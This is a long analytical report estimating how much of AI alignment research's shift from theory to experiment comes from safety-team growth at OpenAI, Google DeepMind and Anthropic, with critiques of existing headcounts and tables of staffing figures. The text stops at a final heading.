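# How much of alignment's swing to empirical work is growth in the safety teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

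## The question and the idea of a composition effect

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the aims people intend for them and no others. Technical alignment research covers how engineers train, inspect and constrain these systems, but not law, policy or advocacy. Several hundred people do this work, in universities, non-profit organisations, government institutes and the companies that build the most capable AI models. Three of those companies ("the three labs" in this report) have well-known technical alignment teams: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; and Anthropic, which makes Claude. A "lab safety team" is the staff at one of the three labs whose main job is technical research on the safety of advanced AI.

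Much of early alignment research was mathematics and philosophical argument about machines that nobody had yet built. Most alignment research now consists of experiments on language models. Researchers may have come to think less of theory, or three companies that favor experiments may have hired many people while everyone else carried on as before. Both explanations could be partly true, and the question is how much of the change is due to the companies' hiring.

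### Theoretical and empirical work

80,000 Hours' career guide *AI safety technical research* places most of the field on a spectrum. At one end researchers experiment with current systems to learn what will work, and at the other they reason, conceptually or mathematically, about how to make future systems safe. To count people, we have to divide the spectrum somewhere. We call alignment research theoretical if its main output is proofs, formal models or conceptual argument, and empirical if its main output is experiments on trained AI models.

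Research on "tiling agents" is a clear case of theory. Researchers try to prove under what conditions a system that can rewrite itself would keep its original goals, and the proofs don't require such a system to exist. On the empirical side, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, to detect when the model was being deceptive. Both lines of work appear in Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual catalogue of research agendas.

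Plenty of work is hard to classify as either theoretical or empirical. In a method called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a weaker judge can find the truth. Arb Research's debate category includes both a new protocol, which is largely complexity theory, and a test of whether AI debate helps people assess controversial claims. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, develops formal explanations of what neural networks do. Arb Research classes this work as theory, but a commenter on the forum post *PSA* describes it as an ambitious form of interpretability, the mostly experimental study of what goes on inside trained models.

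Older classifications do not settle such cases either. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) summarises a data-driven survey by Kirchner and colleagues that found five clusters in the alignment literature. One of them, foundational work, is close to theory as defined above and includes agent foundations, the formal study of agency and decision-making. But a cluster that the summary labels empirical includes assistance games, a mathematical model of a machine that is unsure what its user wants. Using the clusters unchanged would therefore count some theorists as experimentalists.

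The total also depends on who is counted as working on alignment. The post *PSA* says that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI, and it lists only ARC, one newly announced group, parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered individuals. Theory makes up a large part of the work on that list. A commenter replies that a few hundred people do direct alignment work if the count includes those who study and improve the alignment of existing models. Counting more experimental work as alignment makes theory's share smaller, even if nobody has changed jobs.

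The theory share of a group is the fraction of its technical alignment researchers who are theoretical researchers. Across the field, this share has fallen since 2017, though the direction of the change is easier to support than its size. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists organisations with their founding years and estimated staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where two people working half time count as one. Organisations founded in 2021 or later total 475 FTEs, of which 10 are at groups classed as agent foundations or theoretical research, compared with 12 of 154 at older organisations. These totals don't provide a measured theory share for 2017, because they compare organisations by founding date and rely on a single staff estimate for each organisation, applied unchanged to every year since its founding.

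### How a share can fall while nobody changes direction

A composition effect is a change in an average or a share that arises because some groups grow faster than others, not because anything changes within a group. The United States had a large one in April 2020, when it lost 21 million jobs but average hourly earnings were about 8 per cent higher than a year before. *The Pandemic's Effect on Measured Wage Growth* (Rouse and Gimbel, 2021) explains this with three workers who earn $10, $20 and $60 an hour, an average of $30. If the worker earning $10 loses their job, the average rises to $40, even though neither of the other two got a raise.

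Records that follow individuals make it possible to measure how much of a change in an average comes from composition. Howard, Rich and Tracy, in *Pandemic pushed the U.S. into recession … and hourly wages rose?*, matched people's answers to a large household survey with their answers twelve months later. This let them separate the wage growth of people who had work at both dates from the effect of people entering or leaving work. Between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, growth in average earnings in the survey rose by 7 percentage points, and entries and exits accounted for 5.3 of them. The official series, built from employers' payrolls, showed a rise of only 3 points over the same months, so the finding that composition explains about three-quarters of the rise applies only to the survey. They also found composition effects in ordinary years, usually pulling average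 wage growth down slightly, so the useful question is how large the effect is.

The same arithmetic applies to research fields. Suppose a field has 20 theorists and 20 experimentalists, so the theory share is 50 per cent. Companies then enter the field and hire 60 new experimentalists. The theory share falls to 20 per cent, 20 researchers out of 100, although no theorist has left and nobody has changed direction. The share is still 50 per cent among the original 40 researchers, and it has always been zero in the companies. The overall share fell only because the companies grew from none of the field to 60 per cent of it.

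Even with 10 more theorists, their share of the field would have fallen, to 30 in 110, or about 27 per cent. An observer who saw only the two headline figures might easily mistake such a fall for a turn away from theory.

The toy example is simpler than the real field in at least one way, because its companies employ no theorists. As examples of theoretical work at the labs, 80,000 Hours names Anthropic's research on conditioning predictive models and Google DeepMind's Causal Incentives Working Group. If the labs employ some theorists, their growth lowers the theory share by less than the toy example suggests.

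### Four explanations

Several histories could lie behind the fall in the theory share. The three labs' safety teams may have outgrown the rest of the field while hiring mainly experimentalists. New organisations outside the labs may have done the same thing. Theorists may have left, or taken up experiments. Funders may have moved money from theory to experiment. The toy field gets from 50 to 20 per cent by any of these routes (the numbers are again invented):

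| What happens in the toy field | Theorists | Experimentalists | Theory share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| The three labs hire 60 experimentalists | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| New organisations outside the labs hire 60 experimentalists | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 12 theorists switch to experiments | 8 | 32 | 20% |
| Funders end 12 theorists' grants and pay 12 new experimentalists instead | 8 | 32 | 20% |

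A count of the whole field can distinguish growth from replacement, because the number of theorists stays at 20 with growth and drops to 8 with replacement. It can't separate the labs' hiring from hiring elsewhere unless it is broken down by employer. Distinguishing a theorist's change of mind from a funder's decision requires individual career histories and grant records.

People who discuss the shift tend to contrast hiring at the labs with researchers changing their minds, which leaves out the new organisations. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists five groups founded in 2023 or 2024 that test or interpret models (the UK's AI Security Institute, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce). Their estimated staff total 144 FTEs, against 85 for the three labs together, although the author concedes that the estimates for Anthropic and Google DeepMind may be too low. Growth at these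 groups is also a composition effect, so attributing the whole effect to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would credit them with other organisations' hiring.

The explanations also overlap. A theorist who joins Anthropic and starts running experiments has switched to empirical work and also enlarged a lab safety team. A foundation that funds a new testing organisation has chosen where the field should grow, even if no theorist loses a grant. A lab can also hire people who would otherwise have joined a university group, so that part of its growth is a loss elsewhere. Headcounts can't remove these overlaps, but they can limit how much of the swing each explanation must account for.

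### What the answer would show about expert opinion

People may treat the theory share as a kind of poll. If the people who know most about alignment are moving out of theory, a newcomer choosing a career or a foundation choosing grants has some reason to follow them. This inference is reasonable when theorists switch, because they know the theoretical work firsthand and are giving up years of training.

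It is much weaker when the share falls because companies hire. In the toy field, the decisions of a few managers produce the whole drop of 30 points, while the 40 researchers who were there at the start have not changed their views. The managers may have had reasons that have little to do with how promising theory is. They have models to test before release and access to those models that outsiders lack. Experiments also need more people. Many of the contributors to empirical research are engineers, as 80,000 Hours notes, while theory has fewer positions to offer, especially for people who carry out research that others lead. Headcount is therefore only a loose measure of how highly a lab rates each approach. A lab that rated the two equally and started one project in each might still end up with one theorist and half a dozen experimentalists.

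Hiring by the labs is still weak evidence about expert opinion, because the people who run their safety teams are experts themselves, and a company that believed theory was the bottleneck could hire theorists. Some of the recruits also chose experiments when they could have done mathematics. But these are the judgements of employers and newcomers, and they don't show that people who had worked on theory changed their minds.

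A large composition effect also would not show that experts think well of theory, since they may have thought poorly of it all along. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, writes that she is sceptical of most of the theoretical alignment research she has seen, and that among researchers who share her view of the problem, she tends to be more excited by those running machine-learning experiments. She makes an exception for ARC and discloses that its founder is her husband. A commenter on *PSA* says that theory is in a slump because it is hard to see how abstract work fits the way companies now build language models.

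A reply in the same discussion quotes its writer's own argument from ten years earlier that "prosaic" AGI (human-level AI built from known techniques, without new ideas about how intelligence works) should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. According to the reply, many theorists in the *PSA* thread's sense had long expected systems like today's to scale up, so the success of language models need not have changed their minds. Researchers who expect such systems can also do theory about them, as ARC does. The theory share measures only researchers' choice of method, which is separate from their view of which machines matter.

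Asking researchers what they believe is a more direct way to find out. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 alignment researchers. Surveys have their own problems, mainly with who chooses to reply, but a company can't change one researcher's answer by hiring another.

### Earlier attempts at an answer

Nobody appears to have published a calculation of how many percentage points of the fall in the theory share are due to the labs' growth and how many to anything else. The closest thing is an essay, *The Field of AI Alignment*, which gives a causal explanation without numbers. It mainly argues that selection favours people who work on easy problems, whether or not those are the right problems. In its invented example, Alice takes up a hard theoretical problem, sees after some months that she is getting nowhere, and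 leaves for policy work. Bob takes up a more tractable problem, gets small results, and keeps his funding. If this happens across a field, most of the people who remain will be those who, like Bob, chose more tractable problems.

The essay treats the labs as a special case of the same process, in which a chief executive who wants to build advanced AI quickly, and also needs a safety strategy, adopts whichever safety thinker's views are easiest to reconcile with racing ahead. But the essay puts most of the blame on recruitment through the effective altruism movement's university clubs, arguing that this brings in too few people with the technical depth to make progress on the hard problems.

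So the essay attributes the shift to lab influence, departing theorists, funders who reward visible output, and a filter on who enters the field, but it offers no way to weigh these factors against each other. One reviewer disputes the essay's premise, pointing out that the field grows every year and that many agent-foundations approaches are growing with it. The reviewer also argues that much of what the essay condemns is sensible attention to problems people can solve. Neither the essay nor the reviewer gives headcounts.

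## Choosing a headcount of the field

To measure a composition effect in alignment, we need to know the size of the field, the size of the three labs' safety teams, and the number of theorists inside and outside those teams, all at two dates. Nobody appears to have published a count that supplies all of this. Some people have listed organisations and estimated the staff of each, but without showing what kind of research the staff do. Others have listed research agendas, meaning lines of work with shared aims and methods, and guessed how many people pursue each one, but these lists don't show who pays the researchers.

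A list of named individuals could show both. One attempt is AI Watch, a database that 80,000 Hours drew on in 2022 to estimate that about 300 people were working to reduce existential risk from AI, with a 90 per cent interval of 100 to 1,500. The estimate included people in policy. The fuller counts start from organisations, and the best known are by Stephen McAleese, who compiled *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* and made a similar count three years earlier.

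### The 2022 count

In 2022 McAleese defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, and he classed both conceptual and machine learning research as technical. He listed 21 organisations and university groups and gave a best estimate of the safety headcount at each, with lower and upper bounds. Where he could, he used staff pages or asked people who worked there. For Google DeepMind he counted the people who wrote the publications that the company had tagged as safety research, and for OpenAI he decided himself which publications were safety research.

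McAleese's estimates add up to 277 full-time-equivalent researchers, with a range from 99 to 558. He got the range by adding up all the lower bounds and all the upper bounds, as if every estimate were wrong in the same direction. Independent errors would partly cancel, so in that respect the range is too wide. But a definition that was too strict or too loose would bias every estimate in the same direction, and those errors would not cancel.

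The largest row by far is "Other", with 80 people, or 29 per cent of the total. McAleese first entered 50 people for the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post alignment work. A commenter pointed out that several of its leading authors were already listed under their employers. McAleese then looked up everyone who had posted there in about the previous six months and kept those who worked at none of the listed organisations. They include independent researchers, students, academics at other universities and participants in training programmes. His lower and upper bounds for the row are 15 and 150.

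Many of the field's theorists may be in the "Other" row. An independent researcher can do mathematics without a computing budget, and one of McAleese's examples is John Wentworth, who works on a theory of how minds form concepts. McAleese later classed two organisations on the list as theoretical, ARC and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is the oldest group in his data. They had 12 people between them. If one in six of the 80 people in the "Other" row were theorists, that row would have about 13, more than both organisations together.

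### The 2025 count

For the new edition, McAleese searched the web for organisations, partly with an AI research tool from Google, and then visited their sites. He estimated staff from team pages, LinkedIn and published work, settling on what he calls "an intuitive guess". By September 2025 he put the technical field at about 600 FTEs. His corrected figure is 604 at active organisations, or 629 with three groups that had closed or given up technical research, which matches the sum of the rows in the corrected table. The total printed under the table is still 645, which comes from an earlier version. A commenter on that version noticed that it listed Apart Research twice.

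The count more than doubled in three years, from 277 to 604, but part of that increase comes from a longer list rather than growth in the field. Thirteen entries in the 2025 table have founding dates of 2021 or earlier but no row of their own in the 2022 table. They include the Stanford Center for AI Safety and the training programme MATS, with 20 FTEs each. Together the thirteen account for 96 FTEs, though McAleese may have counted some of these people under "Other" in 2022. The 2025 list also includes companies that protect AI systems against attack, and McAleese told a commenter that it covers misuse as well as misalignment, so its scope is wider.

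The 2025 table no longer has an "Other" row. It lists Steven Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy individually but has no general entry for independents. Arb Research still names Wentworth as a contributor to two theoretical agendas in 2025, yet no row in McAleese's table obviously includes him. Comparing the two tables directly therefore drops a group that probably leaned towards theory and adds groups that do little of it, so the theory share would fall even if no researcher had moved.

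Some of the staff estimates also changed for no clear reason. McAleese gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, 25 researchers in 2022 and 10 in 2025. A commenter from the centre called the later figure a major undercount and estimated 18, which would reduce the centre's loss from 15 people to 7.

The same commenter also objected more broadly that many academics do safety research full time without calling it that or belonging to a safety organisation, and that many Chinese groups are missing, including some that describe themselves as working on AI safety. The table has one group at a Chinese university, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University. McAleese accepted the point about academics, and said he was counting people at AI safety organisations as a stand-in for the field. He had already suspected, in the forum thread *what happened to the only 400 people work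 in ai safety*, that safety research in universities had grown faster than the new organisations he was tracking.

Academics missing from the headcount make the labs' share of the field look too large. Commenters also thought McAleese's figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were too low, which would make that share look too small. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

### A history in which no organisation grows

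The most serious problem for our purpose is that the 2025 edition's time series uses a single staff estimate for each organisation in every year since that organisation was founded. It counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind every year from 2010, 15 at OpenAI from 2016, and 40 at Anthropic from 2021.

Such a series changes only when an organisation is founded or closes. It would look the same if OpenAI's safety team had tripled or halved. McAleese fits a growth rate of 21 per cent a year to the series, but that rate measures how quickly new organisations appeared, weighted by their size today, not hiring. The labs' share of the field even appears to shrink, from 45 of 110 FTEs in 2017 to 85 of 604 in 2025, because the rest of the field gains new organisations while the figures for OpenAI and Google DeepMind stay constant.

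In the 2022 edition, McAleese instead assumed that each organisation had grown in a straight line from zero at its founding to its present size. This at least allows for growth, but the estimate uses only the founding year and the latest headcount, so it can't show a burst of hiring or a wave of departures. McAleese concedes that a straight line would be wrong for an organisation that grew quickly and then levelled off.

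These assumptions greatly change the figures for the early years, as the table below shows. The top row gives numbers McAleese printed, and the other rows are calculated from his lists.

| Basis of the estimate | Assumed growth inside organisations | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Todd's rough estimate, made in 2022 | None stated | about 30 | – |
| McAleese's 2022 list | Straight line from zero | 39 | 54 |
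| McAleese's 2025 list | Straight line from zero | 35 | 44 |
| McAleese's 2025 list | Present size in every year | 110 | 134 |

The 110 for 2017 consists of 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 each at OpenAI and David Krueger's group, 10 each at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and 20 across five smaller entries. On the straight-line assumption, the same list gives 14 at Google DeepMind, 7 at MIRI, 6 at the Future of Humanity Institute, and a total of about 8 across the other eight entries. The calculation from the 2022 list uses the staff figures that McAleese entered into his growth model, a few of which he later revised downwards.

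Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated in 2022 that the field had about ten groups of about ten researchers each, up from about 30 people in 2017. He later said that this was off the top of his head and missed the most recent year's growth, so his 2017 figure is only weak evidence for the lower totals. A commenter who was around in 2015 also gave them some support, saying he would have guessed at most 30 people then, whereas McAleese's chart showed about 50. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high and blamed the constant-size assumption. For 2018, projecting later lists backwards appears to be the best method available.

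Another commenter suggested that McAleese's current total might be 50 to 100 per cent too low, because his estimates for past years keep rising. In 2022 he estimated that the field had under 50 people in 2016, and in 2025 he estimated over 100 for the same year. The commenter inferred that he keeps finding researchers he had missed. McAleese replied that he had added organisations and changed the growth model. For 2017, at least, the change of model accounts for the whole revision, because with the same straight-line assumption the longer 2025 list gives a slightly smaller total than the 2022 list. The 2025 total may still be too low, but the upward revisions are poor evidence of that.

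A field of 30 to 40 FTEs is therefore a more reasonable starting point for 2017 than 110. Even that range leaves out most independent researchers, because the row for Alignment Forum authors in McAleese's earlier growth model starts in 2018.

### One label for each organisation

To track the theory share we also need to know what people work on, but McAleese gives each organisation a single category. He labels all of Anthropic "interpretability", all of OpenAI "LLM safety" (research on large language models) and all of Google DeepMind "misc technical AI safety research". None of these is a theoretical category, so the theory share inside the three labs comes out as zero in every year, regardless of what their staff worked on.

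The labels are crude even as descriptions of experimental work. Arb Research lists 13 safety teams at Anthropic, and interpretability is only one of them. Under *Google Deepmind*, the same review's website lists the Causal Incentives Working Group separately from teams for interpretability, oversight and risk assessment. It also names Jonah Brown-Cohen, who co-wrote the largely theoretical debate protocol mentioned earlier. McAleese's theoretical categories contain only 12 active FTEs worldwide, so a few theorists in a team of 30 would matter a good deal.

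McAleese's count also hides theorists outside the labs. It puts all 50 FTEs at the UK's AI Security Institute under "evals", the testing of models for dangerous abilities. But the institute funds research on asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a safety method would work given enough data, training time and computing capacity. Arb Research estimates that 5 to 10 FTEs work on this and names the institute first. If most of them are on its staff, an organisation classed as experimental employs about as many theorists as ARC and Dovetail Research, two of the groups McAleese classes as theoretical.

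The largest category, "Misc technical AI safety research", holds 190 of the 604 active FTEs. McAleese describes it as mostly empirical work that is difficult to put anywhere else, so it is unclear how much of it is theory.

Labelling each organisation as entirely theoretical or entirely empirical also fixes the result of any calculation in advance. If the labels never change, the theory share can fall only when empirical organisations grow relative to theoretical ones. Even with a perfect staff history, the calculation would therefore attribute 100 per cent of the swing to changes in the sizes of organisations. It would not count a theorist at Google DeepMind who took up experiments as a change.

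### Counting by research agenda

Arb Research avoids this problem by classifying the work itself. Its 2025 review divides technical safety research into about 70 agendas and gives most of them an estimate in FTEs, usually as a wide range. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. Its section on theory contains these agendas:

| Agenda | What researchers try to do | Estimated FTEs |
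|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Define agency, optimisation and related ideas mathematically | None given |
| Tiling agents | Show when a system that modifies itself keeps its goals | 1–10 |
| High-actuation spaces | Describe a system's goals independently of its hardware | 1–10 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | Prove that safety methods work given enough resources | 5–10 |
| Heuristic explanations | Explain formally what neural networks compute | 1–10 |
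| Behaviour alignment theory | Model how powerful systems would behave | 1–10 |
| Other corrigibility | Find obstacles to building systems that accept correction | 1–10 |
| Natural abstractions | Explain how minds form concepts and translate between them | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Build a mathematical theory of agents and their alignment | 3 |

The estimates add up to between 14 and 73 FTEs, excluding agent foundations. Even the lower end is above the 12 active FTEs in McAleese's theoretical categories, so some theorists apparently work at places he classed differently or outside the organisations on his list.

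The sum isn't a headcount, because the same person can appear under several agendas, as *Methodology*, the review's account of its own procedure, explains. Abram Demski, for example, appears under both agent foundations and tiling agents, and Wentworth under both natural abstractions and behaviour alignment theory. Someone who split the year between two agendas should count as half an FTE in each, but nothing suggests that the reviewers knew how people divided their time. The review also lists some theory outside the theory section. An agenda that applies game theory to groups of AI systems, with an estimated 10 FTEs, is under a different heading, and the theoretical part of debate is in another place still.

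The empirical agendas are far larger. Arb Research estimates that 100 to 200 FTEs work on reverse engineering, the attempt to work out a network's internal algorithms, and more than 100 on testing what models can do. The largest agenda is "iterative alignment", adjusting a model's behaviour through further rounds of training. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 FTEs work on this "in some sense", and says that at most labs the teams that refine models after their initial training do it.

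Theorists' share of the field depends heavily on whether those 500 people are counted. If there were 50 theorists in the world, a number picked only for illustration, they would be 8 per cent of McAleese's 604 FTEs. If we added the 500 people working on iterative alignment, the theorists' share would fall below 5 per cent, and nearly all the additional people would work at AI companies. Whether to count them is debatable, since they do make models behave better. But an analyst who leaves such people out in 2017 and includes them in 2025 will find a large swing towards experiments at the labs, mostly because the definition changed.

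Comparing one year's review with another carries the same risk. The categories change with each edition. For 2025 the reviewers stopped dividing work mainly into controlling AI systems and understanding them, and instead divided it into methods that treat a model as a black box and methods that look inside it. They also split and merged many agendas. They spent about two hours on each entry, up from about one in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024). The number of links rose from about 300 to about 800 between those editions, which the reviewers attribute both to looking harder and to growth in the field.

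The review may also undercount theory in particular. Its compilers say they mostly capture work that is ready to write up as a paper and usually miss research at an earlier stage. They also set aside agendas that produced nothing public during the year, so a theorist who spends 18 months on a proof could easily drop out of one edition and return in the next. *Methodology* puts the field's growth at around 20 per cent a year, close to McAleese's 21, but doesn't explain how the reviewers got that figure, so it adds little confirmation.

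### Since 2025

McAleese does not seem to have published a count for 2026, and Arb Research's latest review covers work up to the end of November 2025. The nearest thing to an update is a newspaper column by Olson (2026). *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* roughly estimates the number of safety staff at AI companies and concludes that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Olson's concerns include factual errors and effects on users' mental health, so her idea of safety work is broader than technical alignment research, and her estimate can't simply be added to McAleese's series.

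Trainees have become a bigger problem for any new count. By one estimate from April 2026, 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete AI safety research fellowships that year, several times the number of FTEs in McAleese's count of the whole technical field. Most of these programmes last only part of a year, so their participants amount to fewer FTEs than that, but counting them at only one of the two dates could change the theory share more than anything the three labs did.

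### A checklist for a usable count

For now, McAleese's 277 is the best-documented total for 2022 and his 604 is a reasonable one for 2025, provided nobody reads the difference between them as growth alone. A new count could avoid most of the trouble by meeting four conditions:

- Use the same definition at both dates. If security staff, or people who refine models after training, count in 2025, the counter has to look for them in 2017 as well.
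- Date the staff by year. Each person needs a year of arrival and, where it applies, a year of departure, because a current team page cannot show how large the team used to be.
- Classify people individually, by their main output in the year in question. Someone who proves theorems at Google DeepMind is a theorist, and someone who divides the year evenly between proofs and experiments counts as half of each.
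- Keep independents in, with students and trainees on a separate line, so that readers can see how much the theory share depends on them.

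## Counting the safety teams at the three labs

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their safety teams, and they declined to give Olson staff figures for her column on safety headcounts. The four available figures come from a remark by a Google DeepMind staff member, a former OpenAI employee's recollection, testimony in a lawsuit, and a web-search firm that Olson hired.

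These numbers differ mostly because they cover different jobs. The narrow definition includes only people who mainly do technical research on the safety of advanced AI. A wide definition includes everyone who works to make the company's AI safe, such as staff who block harmful requests, investigate misuse, write the rules for a model's behaviour or protect the company's systems from intruders. At OpenAI, the largest wide figure is 13 times the smallest narrow one.

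### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has come closest to giving a figure. In August 2024 a member of its staff said its AGI alignment and frontier safety teams could defensibly be counted as anywhere between 30 and 50 people, depending on where one draws the teams' boundary. Frontier safety means testing the company's most capable models for dangerous abilities and planning what to do if they have them. Even the upper figure excludes people who work on the safety of current products or on making models withstand inputs designed to make them fail.

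The teams had grown by 39 per cent in 2023 and by 37 per cent in the first part of 2024. Google DeepMind calculated both rates using one boundary for the teams, but expected other boundaries to give similar results. Dividing the range of 30 to 50 people by 1.37 gives 22 to 36 at the end of 2023, and dividing again by 1.39 gives 16 to 26 at the end of 2022. The teams therefore nearly doubled in about 20 months, which McAleese's constant figure of 30 does not show.

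There is no count for 2017. If the team grew in a straight line from zero in 2010 to its size at the end of 2022, it had 9 to 15 people at the end of 2017. McAleese's list gives 14 on the same assumption. These projections agree partly because they share that assumption. But 30 people in 2017 looks too high, since the team would have had to shrink over the next five years before doubling.

There is little information after August 2024. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe the AGI Safety and Alignment Team's work but don't say how many people are on the team. They say that much of the frontier safety work took place inside the team in 2024, and that this work has since expanded and spread to a huge number of teams across Google. Counting only the named team at both dates would miss this growth and could even make the effort appear to shrink, but a count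 of everyone who now contributes would include security engineers and product staff for whom safety may be one task among several.

The team's own work has also moved closer to Google's products. The team used to avoid work that was a current priority for Gemini, Google's main family of models, but one of its newer groups now works closely with the Gemini teams to get safety improvements into released models. In 2024 a separate unit, Gemini Safety, handled safety training for those models, but even then Google DeepMind didn't sharply separate that unit's projects from the AGI team's. An outsider applying the narrow definition in 2026 would find it even harder to separate them.

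| Date | People | Who is included | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2017 | 9–15 | AGI safety | Straight line from zero in 2010 to the 2022 range |
| 2018–2021 | No figure | – | – |
| End of 2022 | 16–26 | AGI alignment and frontier safety | 2024 range and the teams' growth rates |
| End of 2023 | 22–36 | AGI alignment and frontier safety | 2024 range and the teams' growth rates |
| August 2024 | 30–50 | AGI alignment and frontier safety | Member of Google DeepMind's staff |
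| September 2025 | 30 | Technical safety researchers | McAleese |
| July 2026 | No figure | Frontier safety work now spread across Google | Shah and Farquhar |

McAleese's estimate of 30 people for 2025 is at the bottom of the range that Google DeepMind's staff considered defensible a year earlier, when the teams were growing quickly, so the commenters who told him it was too low were probably right.

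### OpenAI

OpenAI's team is harder to track because many people have left and the company has often reorganised it. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, writes that the company has employed a large number of researchers on AGI safety since its founding, but gives no early figure. McAleese estimated 15 safety researchers for 2025. If the team was already that size in 2017, it had 15 people then; if it grew linearly from zero in 2016, it had about 2. The lower figure is probably too low, given Goldman's description.

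The first well-known departures from OpenAI were those of Anthropic's seven co-founders. They left in 2020 according to The Information, though Olson dates Dario Amodei's exit to 2021. It is unclear how many of the seven had worked mainly on safety. A safety researcher who moves between the two companies doesn't change the total for the three labs, so counting Anthropic's recruits without subtracting OpenAI's losses would overstate the labs' growth.

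In 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI systems more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team, and OpenAI promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. That August Daniel Kokotajlo, who had researched AI governance at OpenAI until April, told Goldman that only about 16 of the roughly 30 staff who had been working on AGI safety remained. Goldman's article names ten people who had left, including Sutskever, Leike and another co-founder, John Schulman.

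Kokotajlo's numbers are the best available for that period, but they are one person's recollection, given four months after he left OpenAI. His count of 30 may include governance researchers like himself, whom the narrow definition leaves out. The 16 are only the people who remained from an earlier group, so OpenAI's safety staff was larger than that if it had hired replacements. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record but did not offer a different count.

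McAleese's straight line fits this history badly. It would put OpenAI at about 13 safety researchers in 2024 and 15 the following year, but Kokotajlo describes a group twice that size losing almost half its members within months.

Team closures are a poor measure of how many people stopped doing safety research. Kokotajlo said that some former superalignment staff had moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects. Rosie Campbell, who also worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she left at the end of 2024 after the company disbanded two safety teams, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*. In February 2026 OpenAI closed another group, Mission Alignment. Working out how any of these closures changed headcount would require knowing where each member went next.

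Campbell was speaking at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's future. The largest figure for any lab, about 200 people, came from the same trial in May 2026. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, described the company's safety work in court, and The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026) reports the total and the groups he listed. The safety systems team builds guardrails and runs evaluations. A preparedness team handles the company's framework for severe risks, an alignment team works on training, and a model policy team writes the document on how models should behave. Further teams carry out investigations. Kolter added that other teams had taken over some of the research of two dissolved teams, superalignment and AGI readiness.

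Kolter had better access to the facts than anyone scraping the web, and he was under oath. But as a director of a company whose commitment to safety was being challenged in court, he also had a reason to define safety work broadly. Of the groups he listed, only the alignment team clearly fits the narrow definition, though some of the people who run evaluations or work on preparedness would too. The Verge doesn't say how many people are in each group.

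| Date | People | Who is included | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2–15 | Technical safety researchers | McAleese's 2025 figure, carried back in two ways |
| 2018–2023 | No figure | – | – |
| Early 2024 | About 30 | Staff working on AGI safety | Kokotajlo, in Goldman |
| August 2024 | About 16 | Those still there from the group of 30 | Kokotajlo, in Goldman |
| September 2025 | 15 | Technical safety researchers | McAleese |
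| May 2026 | About 200 | Everyone working on safety | Kolter, in The Verge |

Most of the increase in the People column for OpenAI's safety team, from 15 to 200 in eight months, must come from the change of definition.

### Anthropic

For Anthropic, the public figures mostly cover the whole company. The earliest is from April 2022, when Anthropic described itself as a team of around 40, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). McAleese's constant figure of 40 safety researchers could hold at that date only if every employee was a safety researcher, which is implausible. The straight-line assumption gives about 10 safety researchers in 2022, which is possible.

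Anthropic then grew very fast. The Information puts its staff at roughly 300 in December 2023 and around 3,000 in May 2026. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public by filing its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the American financial regulator. The filing lists about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 at the end of September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). Those figures are consistent with an amended version of the filing, in which Anthropic says its headcount grew more than fivefold over the same period, as Rai (2026) reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

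These totals can't be used to estimate the size of the safety team. If Anthropic had 10 safety researchers in April 2022 and the team then grew as fast as the company, it would have had about 1,300 by September 2026, more than twice McAleese's estimate for the whole technical field a year earlier. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, and selling a product takes engineers, salespeople and operations staff. The totals still give a useful upper limit on the team's size in the early years, when the whole company was small.

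The latest figure for safety staff alone is 119, from March 2026. It comes from Glass.ai, the London business intelligence firm that Olson asked to investigate when the labs would not help.

| Date | Safety staff | Whole company | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2020 | None | None | Company did not yet exist |
| April 2022 | No figure; at most 40 | About 40 | Financial Express |
| December 2023 | No figure | About 300 | The Information |
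| End of 2024 | No figure | About 940 | IBTimes UK |
| September 2025 | 40, narrow definition | No figure | McAleese |
| March 2026 | 119, wide definition | No figure | Glass.ai, in Mint |
| May 2026 | No figure | About 3,000 | The Information |
| 30 September 2026 | No figure | 5,300 | IBTimes UK |

### Glass.ai's count

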